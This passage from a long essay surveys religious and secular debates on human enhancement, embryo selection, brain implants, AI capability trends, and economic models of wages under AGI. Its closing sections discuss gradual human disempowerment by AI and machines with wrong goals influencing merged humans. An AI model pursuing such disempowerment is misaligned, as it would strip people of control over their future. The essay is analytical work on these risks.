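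Deification is central to Orthodox Christianity. In the fourteenth century, the monk Gregory Palamas taught that people can share in God's energies, his activity in the world, but never in his essence, so a deified person is still a creature. Orthodox Christians seek deification through prayer, the sacraments and fasting. Fasting is almost the reverse of enhancement, because the person practises wanting less.

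Nikolai Fyodorov, an Orthodox believer and Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that God wanted people to use science to bring all their ancestors back to life. He expected them to settle other planets to make room. The Orthodox theologian Georges Florovsky found little that was Christian in this, because it relied so much on human effort and so little on grace. Fyodorov did notice an injustice that most later transhumanists ignore. If science abolished death, the generations that had already died would not benefit.

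Protestants are divided as well. Brent Waters, an American ethicist, is among the firmest opponents. In "Flesh Made Data" (2015), he contrasts the hope of turning people into information with the Christian belief that God took on a human body. Waters thinks that if God was willing to live a finite bodily life, people should not see such a life as something to escape.

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters has defended genetic research and thinks God wants people to be creative. But he complains that transhumanists are naive about progress because they forget sin, the human tendency to turn good things to bad uses. A historian could make the same complaint in secular terms. Officials who would decide which enhancements to forbid share this tendency equally, so it is a reason to limit everyone's power over the technology.

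Ronald Cole-Turner, who taught at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, is more welcoming. In his 2015 article "Going Beyond the Human: Christians and Other Transhumanists", he argues that Christians already hope for a transformed humanity, so they can't object to transformation in itself and have to say what people should become and how. He has a point, because most Christians already believe that God can heal through a surgeon. They would need a further reason to say that God never works through an enhancement.

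### Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist views

In an old rabbinic story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or people's are finer. Akiva says people's are, and shows him ears of wheat and loaves of bread. Many Jewish thinkers draw on the story's idea that God left creation for people to finish.

In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965), Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading Orthodox rabbi, reads the two creation stories in Genesis as descriptions of two sides of human nature. The first Adam gains dignity by mastering the world. Soloveitchik says that people who once died helplessly in epidemics could not claim dignity, while those who build hospitals can. The second Adam is lonely and looks for a relationship with God. Soloveitchik thought that God wants people to be both, but that modern people had forgotten the second. The first Adam's dignity grows with people's power over nature, which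 is nearly the opposite of Leo's idea of dignity.

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, is much more critical. She objects that transhumanists treat the body as an engineering problem and look to technology for the salvation that Jews have traditionally expected from God. She doubts that transhumanists know what a human life is for in the way a baker knows what bread is for, so Akiva's example of the loaves doesn't settle the disagreement.

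Muslims who oppose enhancement often cite a verse of the Qur'an (4:119) in which Satan vows to make people alter God's creation. Jurists have usually distinguished such alteration from medicine, because the Prophet Muhammad said that God sent down a cure for every disease. In 1998, the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca, a body of legal scholars, accepted genetic engineering for preventing and treating disease but rejected its use to improve the human race. Jurists who rely on this distinction between medicine and enhancement face the same hard cases as everyone else, such as He Jiankui's edited twins.

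Other Muslims are more open to such technology. The scholar Aisha Musa took the title of her 2009 paper on radical life extension from a Quranic verse that says Noah lived among his people for a thousand years less fifty (29:14). If a prophet could live that long, great age can't be wrong in itself. Muslim authorities also differ on reproductive technology. Most Sunni jurists forbid couples to use donated eggs or sperm, while Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, permitted it in 1999.

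Buddhism starts from suffering and has no creator whose design humans could spoil. The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving, including the craving to go on existing, so a person who extended her life out of fear of death might strengthen the craving that makes her suffer. Traditional Buddhist cosmology includes beings much like Bostrom's posthumans, gods who live in bliss for immense periods but eventually die and are reborn. Many Buddhists consider a human life more useful than a god's, because a god is too comfortable to seek escape from rebirth. This argument for the value of human limits depends on belief in rebirth rather than in a creator.

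Some Buddhists nevertheless welcome enhancement. James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, thinks that drugs and brain technology could help people become kinder and more attentive. The Dalai Lama told neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be glad to have an electrode that could safely remove his negative emotions without dulling his judgement. The condition about judgement matters because Buddhists seek insight into why they suffer, and a device that only made them feel calm would not provide it.

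### Religious transhumanists

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, has a theological advantage over other religious transhumanists. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, said in an 1844 sermon that God had once been a man and that his listeners must learn to become gods. He also taught that spirit is a fine kind of matter. Leo believes that an infinite distance separates people from God, so no invention could help them cross it. If people differ from God in degree, as Smith's words suggest, science might be one way God wants them to grow. The association therefore regards technology as one of the means God has provided for immortality and resurrection. It is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

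Lincoln Cannon, one of its founders, has also offered a "New God Argument", which borrows from Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We should trust that humanity will survive long enough to gain godlike powers.
2. Beings with such powers would probably be compassionate, because hostile ones would have destroyed themselves first.
3. If they created many worlds like the one they came from, most people like us would live in created worlds.
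4. So, if we expect to become such creators, we should think that compassionate creators probably made us.

The second premise is doubtful. A singleton under a cruel ruler would have no rivals left to fight, so it could survive without compassion. The first premise relies on trust rather than evidence, and hope about the future is not evidence about who created our world. The amount of suffering in the world also counts against a powerful, compassionate creator, as it does in ordinary theology.

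The Christian Transhumanist Association makes a simpler case. Its members believe that God is renewing all of creation and calls on people to help by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. They see research on ageing as a continuation of that work, because Jesus healed the sick and Christians call death an enemy. This is a good reply to the claim that Christians must accept ageing. It gives less support to enhancements that don't relieve suffering, because Jesus is not known to have improved the abilities of healthy people.

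*On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), the association's response to Leo's encyclical, agrees that AI development is becoming reckless and that technical progress needs moral progress to match. It also accepts the warning about sacrificing the vulnerable. But it says that Christian humanism, which it calls a Renaissance philosophy, "may not possess the intellectual tools necessary" for a digital age, and that Christian transhumanism does.

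He doesn't name the tools or describe a case in which a Christian transhumanist would reach a different conclusion from Leo. He also doesn't discuss Leo's claim that people learn to love through their limits, the point on which the two seem most likely to disagree. The label "Renaissance" is odd, since Leo relies mainly on the Bible, Augustine and Aquinas.

A reader of *On the Magnificence of Humanity* asked why the association speaks of becoming "more than human" rather than "more fully human", as if God's creation of humans had not been enough. The question is fair, although Leo himself uses the phrase "more than human". The association's statement of belief says that technology and following Christ will help people become "more human". If its members mean this, their view is closer to Leo's than to Moravec's.

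### "Playing God"

People who say that enhancement is "playing God" may mean that some decisions belong to God alone, as the International Theological Commission says of who is born and who dies. David Hume found the weakness in such claims in an eighteenth-century essay on suicide. He argued that if it is wrong to shorten a life because God has fixed its length, it must also be wrong to lengthen one, and a man who steps out of the way of a falling stone would be interfering with God's plan. Believers who accept medicine have to explain why God reserved some decisions and not others. Many can do so by citing scripture or church teaching, but that will not persuade people who reject those authorities.

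The phrase "playing God" can also be a warning that people lack the wisdom for what they are attempting. In 1980, Catholic, Jewish and Protestant leaders wrote to President Jimmy Carter to express this fear about genetic engineering. A presidential commission on medical ethics asked theologians to explain the objection. It reported in *Splicing Life* (1982) that they were asking for responsibility and did not regard the technology as forbidden in itself. Peters reached a similar conclusion in *Playing God?* (1997), finding little theological content in the phrase.

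The objection is still popular. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, highly religious Americans were much more likely than others to say that editing babies' genes to prevent disease would cross a line. Their unease, like Kass's disgust, may be worth investigating, but if the investigation revealed a real danger, an atheist could object to it too.

### Whether transhumanism is a religion

Tirosh-Samuelson has called transhumanism a "secularist faith", and Waters describes it and Christianity as competing accounts of salvation. These descriptions have some basis. Julian Huxley, who reissued his book *Religion without Revelation* in 1957, openly wanted a new religion based on evolution. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world, in which a corrupt world gives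 way to a perfect one where people live forever in new and better bodies. In 2017, newspapers reported that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had founded a church devoted to a godhead based on AI.

The Vatican would call Levandowski's church idolatry. It warns that an AI could be a more seductive idol than a statue because the AI seems to speak. It adds that people who worshipped such a machine would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made it and supplied everything it learned from.

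Hardly any transhumanists worship anything. They have no shared scripture or ritual, and their forecasts can be publicly proved wrong. Bostrom wrote in a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism that it is not a religion but may give people some of the same things, such as a sense of purpose, which is about right. Socialists and environmentalists also hope for a better world and sometimes fear a catastrophe, and calling their views religious is not evidence about whether a particular claim, such as that the climate is warming, is true.

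Accusing transhumanism of being a religion is odd for a believer, since the Commission doesn't think that being a religion makes a view false. Its objection must be that transhumanists put their faith in the wrong thing.

The comparison suggests a test. If transhumanists believed in superhuman machines mainly because they feared death, they would tend to predict that the machines will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of forecasts of human-level AI in 2012 and did not find it. Many forecasters put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whatever their age. This clustering is a reason to distrust the forecasts, but fear of death doesn't explain it.

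### What a non-believer could accept

Habermas, who is not religious, argued in an October 2001 speech that secular people should try to translate religious ideas before rejecting them. His example was the image of God. Believers hold that God made people free and is utterly different from them, so God's creating them doesn't place any person above another. A human designer would not differ from the child in this way, and so would be one person placed above another. Habermas thought people could see this problem without believing in a creator. His argument about designed children may be too strong, but the translation shows that a religious premise can point to a problem secular people also recognise.

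The belief that everybody has equal worth is harder to translate into secular terms. Babies and some people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia can't reason about what to do, so they don't meet Buchanan's threshold for equal moral status. People who believe that humans are made in the image of God include them without difficulty. A non-believer who wants to include them could borrow Bernard Williams's defence of a preference for human beings, but that would leave open what we owe to posthumans who are no longer human. Buchanan's threshold could help answer that question.

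The Commission fears that people who no longer shared ordinary needs would stop supporting hospitals, and Leo complains that some regions spend money on dreams of enhancement while others lack basic medical equipment. Non-believers could also accept these objections, because neither depends on God. Both would be much weaker if governments made enhancements available to everyone and also paid for the medical equipment.

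A non-believer has much more to lose by accepting the argument from finitude. A Christian who declines a treatment for ageing expects to live again, in a better world, with the people she loves, while an atheist who declines it expects nothing afterwards. The atheist may agree that illness taught her compassion and still think that another healthy century would teach her more.

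## Whether enhancement could keep humans level with machines

Ray Kurzweil thinks people should respond to the fear of obsolescence by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Torres quotes his warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, told an audience in Dubai in 2017 that people would have to merge with machines or become irrelevant. He thought the main obstacle was how slowly information moves between the brain and a computer, especially out of the brain.

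Bill Joy considered merging with machines a loss in itself because he doubted that the resulting people would still be human. Nick Bostrom's doubt is more practical. According to *SRG 4*, notes from the online reading group on *Superintelligence*, he thinks genetic technology might one day produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But he expects machines to end up far ahead anyway, partly because engineers can copy and edit software much more easily than brains. Measurements are relevant to Bostrom's doubt, though they can't settle Joy's objection.

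### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only method of raising intelligence genetically that anyone can buy today. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up a large number of genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Their average gain, compared with choosing at random, is:

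expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × spread of genetic values among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

The first term is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The spread is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the part of intelligence that siblings inherit differently. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) sets it at 7.5 points, the value expected if genes explain half of the variation in IQ in the population and half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings. Accuracy is the correlation between the predicted genetic values and the true ones.

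With a perfect predictor, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. With a predictor accuracy of 0.3, the gain falls to about 3.5 points.

Producing more embryos to choose from adds little. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults, using a score that explained about 4 percent of the variation in IQ. The best of five embryos, about the number a typical IVF cycle produces, gained about 2.5 points, and the best of ten gained about 3. The researchers calculated that a thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. Better predictors would help more, but the gain grows with the square root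 of the variation explained, so doubling the gain would require a score that explains four times as much.

These are averages, and a single child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a future case in which the score explained 15 percent of the variation and the parents were of average intelligence. A child chosen from ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the plausible range ran from 88 to 125, and about one such child in four would still be below the population average. The researchers could check height directly in 28 large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

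### The predictors now on sale

At least two American companies sell such predictions. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026, for NPR) reports that Herasight screens embryos for health risks and for traits including height, longevity and IQ. Herasight's competitor Nucleus Genomics announced in September 2026 that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

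That figure compares the best embryo of ten with the worst, but parents who didn't screen would get an average one. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026) notes that the company's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points. In Shulman and Bostrom's formula, a 7-point gain would require an accuracy of about 0.6.

Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of test because siblings share ancestry and upbringing. Differences in these account for some of a score's success among unrelated people. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 percent among siblings. Nucleus claims 19 percent among siblings for cognitive ability, after adjusting for the unreliability of a test of verbal and numerical reasoning.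 Its siblings were all of European ancestry, and scores of this kind work considerably worse for other populations.

Even *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a hostile critique, estimates a similar gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. It adds that one person's scores differ by 8 points on average when they take the test twice within a month. A couple therefore has good reason not to expect to notice the benefit. This variation matters less for a whole population, because measurement errors largely cancel out over thousands of children while the gain would remain.

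In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both could be partly right, because selecting embryos by score can raise their average intelligence while usually failing to pick the smartest one. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) suggests that governments consider prohibiting the practice, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that appear late in life.

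Selecting for intelligence may also have side effects. Carmi Lab points out that genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism, so parents might unknowingly select for those conditions too. Nobody has followed selected children into adulthood to find out whether this happens.

A better predictor can raise the gain from embryo selection only up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, put that limit at about 9 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos, assuming the predictor captured all the effects of common genetic variants. That might be a worthwhile advantage for a family, but it would not let anybody keep up with a machine that was improving every year.

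### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will be old enough to start a research career in about 2050. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one reader applied I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion to people instead of machines, so that very clever people would breed or design even cleverer ones. Each round would take 20 years or more, however.

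Iterated embryo selection is a proposed way to avoid most of this delay. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom imagined a round taking six months or less. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The main obstacle is making working sperm and eggs from human stem cells. Biologists have done this with mouse cells. The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and technicians would have to guard against inbreeding.

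The predictor might fail too. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains that a polygenic score includes many variants that don't affect intelligence, some of which just tend to be inherited with variants that do. Each round of breeding would break up more of these associations, so the technicians could end up selecting for markers that no longer predict intelligence. Even if everything worked, the babies would need two decades to grow up.

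### Editing embryos

Editing embryos could in principle add variants that neither parent has. He Jiankui edited the embryos of twins and of a third child born in 2019, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so.

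In 2025, several companies nevertheless announced plans for work on embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics stated a similar aim, and Bootstrap Bio was more open about wanting to offer enhancement eventually. The same year, three international gene- and cell-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

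Preventing a disease caused by one faulty gene is far easier than raising intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Scientists would first need to know which variants matter, then change hundreds of them in one embryo without damaging anything else. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, whose company would benefit from progress in this field, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

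### Brain implants

Implants could help adults, so no one would have to wait a generation. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which restore some hearing. Far fewer have implants that let a computer detect their intentions. In a 2024 review, Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people in trials of these implants worldwide, and Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had 21 people in its own trials.

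Brain implants have worked very well for people with paralysis. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease turn attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160, and the implant got roughly one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. The next year, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported about 97 percent accuracy for a man with the same disease, at around 32 words per minute. Neuralink's first patient controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, close to what an able-bodied person can do with a mouse.

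All these devices restore a lost ability. The implant in the Stanford trial picked up the commands the woman's brain was sending to her mouth, but it did not help her think of a better sentence. Even a perfect version would only let her talk as fast as other people, many of whom worry about being left behind by machines.

Bostrom gives several reasons why healthy people would gain little from brain implants. Surgery carries a risk of infection and bleeding, and some Parkinson's patients did worse on tests of verbal fluency and memory after receiving deep brain implants. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so a faster connection would not help much unless the brain could also make sense of the extra information. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts differently.

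Musk can answer that he was talking mainly about output, which is slow. But speech and typing may be slow because thought is. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If people also make decisions at roughly that speed, most of the capacity of a much faster connection would go unused. The estimate covers deliberate behaviour, and an implant might find useful signals that people never express, but nobody has yet shown that such signals would make a healthy person more intelligent.

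### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation, the method behind uploading, would remove the biological limits. But the largest adult brain that researchers have mapped completely, neuron by neuron, is a fruit fly's. The FlyWire project published that map in 2024, showing about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring into a computer model the same year. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active, and most of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct. This is impressive because the researchers mainly used the wiring diagram and guesses about which connections excite and which inhibit. But they gave all the neurons the same basic properties and left out hormones and learning, so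 the model reproduces some reflexes but can't store a memory of where food was last found. A human emulation would have to preserve memories and personality, which would take much more than a larger wiring diagram.

### The pace of the machines

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

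The January table implied that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks mostly involve software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model could replace someone for two working days in a hospital or a school.

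Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and since late 2024 it has climbed about 14 points a year. The index is not an IQ scale and doesn't measure how far a model is from human ability. The tests can also be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems.

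Even with these reservations, AI is improving much faster than biological enhancement could improve humans. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold during a pregnancy. It would be unsafe to assume that trend will last 25 years, but even if progress became ten times slower tomorrow, the horizon would grow more than a hundredfold before a baby born this year turned 25. Her advantage from embryo selection would be about 7 IQ points at best. Biological enhancement could keep up only if AI progress almost stopped, either because it reached some limit or because people stopped it.

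One reader of *SRG 4* suggested that people with greatly enhanced intelligence might help address the dangers of AI, which they could do even if they were less capable than the machines. But they would have to be adults before the dangers arrived. Another reader replied that more intelligent people might also have more dangerous ideas.

### What the human part would contribute

Merging with AI would, in theory, avoid this race because the human part wouldn't need to improve. If a person could add the latest AI to her mind, she would become more capable whenever the AI did. But this would save her from obsolescence only if she made the combination better than the AI alone.

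Computer help once kept humans level with machines in chess. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help, because the amateurs were skilled at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when they combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. Most of the experiments involved making decisions, and the results were more encouraging for creative work.

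An implant would let people consult an AI faster but wouldn't teach them when to overrule it. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant argued that people working with AI would always beat AI alone because people would cover its weak points. Another answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The first participant's argument holds only while AI has weak points that people can cover. Once it has none, a merged person who wanted the best results would do whatever the AI recommended, and the biological part would slow things down.

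Torres thinks a weak kind of merging has already begun. He describes asking a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them could have had the same classmate in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But a student who hands in a chatbot's essay does illustrate a merger in which the human contributes almost nothing.

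A person merged with a machine might still contribute the goals. She could decide what she wanted and leave the rest to the machine, which would keep her in charge even if she added nothing to its intelligence. But that depends on the machine reliably doing what she wants. If engineers can ensure that, she could instruct it by speaking or typing, without surgery. If they can't, connecting it to her brain would give a machine with the wrong goals a direct way to influence what she wants.

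## Whether people would keep their wages and political influence

If people can't keep up with machines, they might still live well beside them, provided they keep an income and a say in government. Most adults now earn their income by working, and companies and governments have to give them some consideration because they need that work. Samuel Butler likewise imagined humans who were safe because the machines needed their work.

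### The comparison with horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* lists the canal among many inventions that let a horse do far more work. Railways took over some of the horses' jobs, but people found new ones for them. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to figures from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017).

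Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors with internal combustion engines then made them unnecessary. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted on the website Afflictor, Nick Bostrom says the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many horses for dog food and glue. Bostrom asks whether something similar could happen to people. If machine labour became cheap enough, wages might fall below what a person needs to stay alive.

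The comparison with horses shows that demand for a kind of worker can collapse after decades of growth, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to the workers. Unlike horses, people can own houses, shares and pension funds, and could own some of the machines that replaced them, so they may have other income when their work loses its value. They can also vote for pensions, and they don't have owners who are free to slaughter them.

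These differences protect some people much better than others. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, so most of them could not live on what they own and would depend on their votes.

### What an hour of work would be worth

Suppose computing costs $4 a unit, and one unit lets a machine write ten reports or clean two offices. Each report then costs 40 cents and each office costs $2. Maria takes an hour to write one report or clean one office. Employers will pay her no more than about 40 cents an hour to write reports or $2 an hour to clean, because above those wages they would buy computing instead.

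Maria can still find work because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo explained two centuries ago. The machine is better than she is at both jobs, but its lead is smaller in cleaning. Every office she cleans frees half a unit of computing, which can write five reports, so an employer gains by hiring her at any wage below $2 an hour. But that wage may not cover her food and rent. Similarly, a farmer in 1950 had no reason to keep a horse if its hay cost more than a tractor's fuel, even though the horse could still pull a plough.

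Maria's wage would be higher if computing were scarce. If companies wanted so much of it for research that the price rose to $40 a unit, the machine would need $20 of computing an hour to clean an office, and she could ask for nearly that much. If the price fell to 40 cents, she could get at most 20 cents an hour. Better software would also lower her wage if it let the machine do the same cleaning with less computing.

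Customers might also prefer a person. If hotel guests would pay $15 extra to have a human clean their room, Maria's hour could be worth $17 to the hotel. But thousands of other people might want the same job, and they would bid the wage down unless enough guests shared the preference. Bostrom suggests that people might keep choosing human athletes, artists and lovers, or might want a musician who consciously experiences the music. He doubts that anyone can tell how common such preferences would be, and points out that engineers might build machines with the same inner life.

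*Superintelligence 17*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the conditions for his forecast that human wages would settle near the price of a machine substitute. The substitutes would have to be cheap and arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. A government could change at least the regulation and the property protection.

### Restrepo's model

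In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to a whole economy under conditions like Maria's. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so output can't keep rising unless more of this work is done or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and defending the country. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges might be supplementary.

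Restrepo proves that machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might do some of it too. If people alone did some essential job, the number of people would limit how much of it got done, and this would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using some computing there as well. Ricardo could be read as saying that machines should specialise and leave the rest to people, but that would leave this limit in place.

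Once machines do all the bottleneck work, total output in the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, is:

output = *A* × (computing available + computing needed to replace all human work)

*A* is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. A worker's wage is *A* multiplied by the computing needed to replace her, measured in the job where replacing her would take the most. In the example, *A* is $4 and replacing Maria takes half a unit an hour, so she earns $2 an hour. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise automating their jobs would save money.

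Wages therefore stop rising with output. Computing keeps growing while the amount of human work doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all of it goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a long time. He estimates the world's present computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second and each human brain's at roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have thousands or even millions of times the power of all existing computers. But a machine needn't imitate a whole brain to write a report, so replacing people's work may take far less computing.

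Workers' pay need not fall even if their share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, which would raise total output. That can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. In an extension of the model where machines also do scientific research, his equation implies that wages would keep growing as technology improved, though more slowly than output.

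The reassurance applies to total wages, so some people could still lose badly. It also assumes that skill and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Hans Moravec expected robots to outbid people for such resources until people could no longer afford to live. Restrepo thinks AGI would help increase the supply of these resources, and that the combined income from work and other scarce resources would rise in any case. But people who own no land might not share in that rise.

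His assumption that computing can replace all work is also open to question. He thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman machine doctor because it lacked that touch. Few would, but no amount of computing can replace a human being for someone who wants to confess to a priest or beat her brother at tennis. The cap on wages wouldn't apply to such work, though there may not be nearly enough of it to employ everyone.

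### Korinek's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about pay. In their model, work consists of tasks of different complexity, and technology can automate increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on a race between automation, which pushes workers into the remaining tasks, and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings, which makes each worker more productive.

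Korinek and Suh find that if automation is slow enough, there is always work for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages could also fall earlier if automation outpaced investment and made labour too abundant. Scarce resources that nobody can produce more of would make the fall worse. Automating research, however, might raise the returns to everything used in production, including labour.

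Part of the difference from Restrepo comes from capital. The workers in his zone can produce what they did before because they need only their own skills. A real carpenter also needs tools, timber and a workshop. If the machine economy could use these more profitably, the carpenter would have to pay more for them or do without.

In JVI's lecture slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek compares an economy with AGI to earlier periods. Before industrialisation, land limited production and population growth could replace workers. In the industrial age, people could build more machines but not more workers, so labour became scarce and valuable. With AGI, they could reproduce labour too. He gives a probability above 10 percent that the industrial pattern continues, which he calls business as usual.

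### Influence without being needed

Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, and his colleagues extend the argument from wages to power in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could permanently lose control of their future even without a hostile machine or any single leap in AI. Theodore Kaczynski described a similar drift, but Kulveit and his colleagues explain it through the institutions that now serve people.

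People influence the economy, culture and the state directly, by spending money, choosing what to watch and voting. They also have indirect influence because all three depend on human work. Companies have to offer pay that people will accept. Ideas and songs spread only if people like them enough to pass them on. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet commanders balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with an automated army and revenue from data centres would have much less to fear from people refusing to cooperate.

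Losses in one area could cause losses in another, even if each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that favoured them, and could pay for machine-made culture that presented those laws as fair. A country that limited its use of the technology to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind its rivals.

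Countries with oil give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Rulers who live on oil revenue can tax their citizens lightly and ignore them more easily, and political scientists have often found that such countries are less likely to become democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and defend its borders, however, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government didn't need its people at all.

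Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Few of them work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their benefits because they vote in large numbers. Voting therefore gives people some power even when they don't work. But pensioners also have the support of workers, who will defend the system because they expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, people without property would have no such allies.

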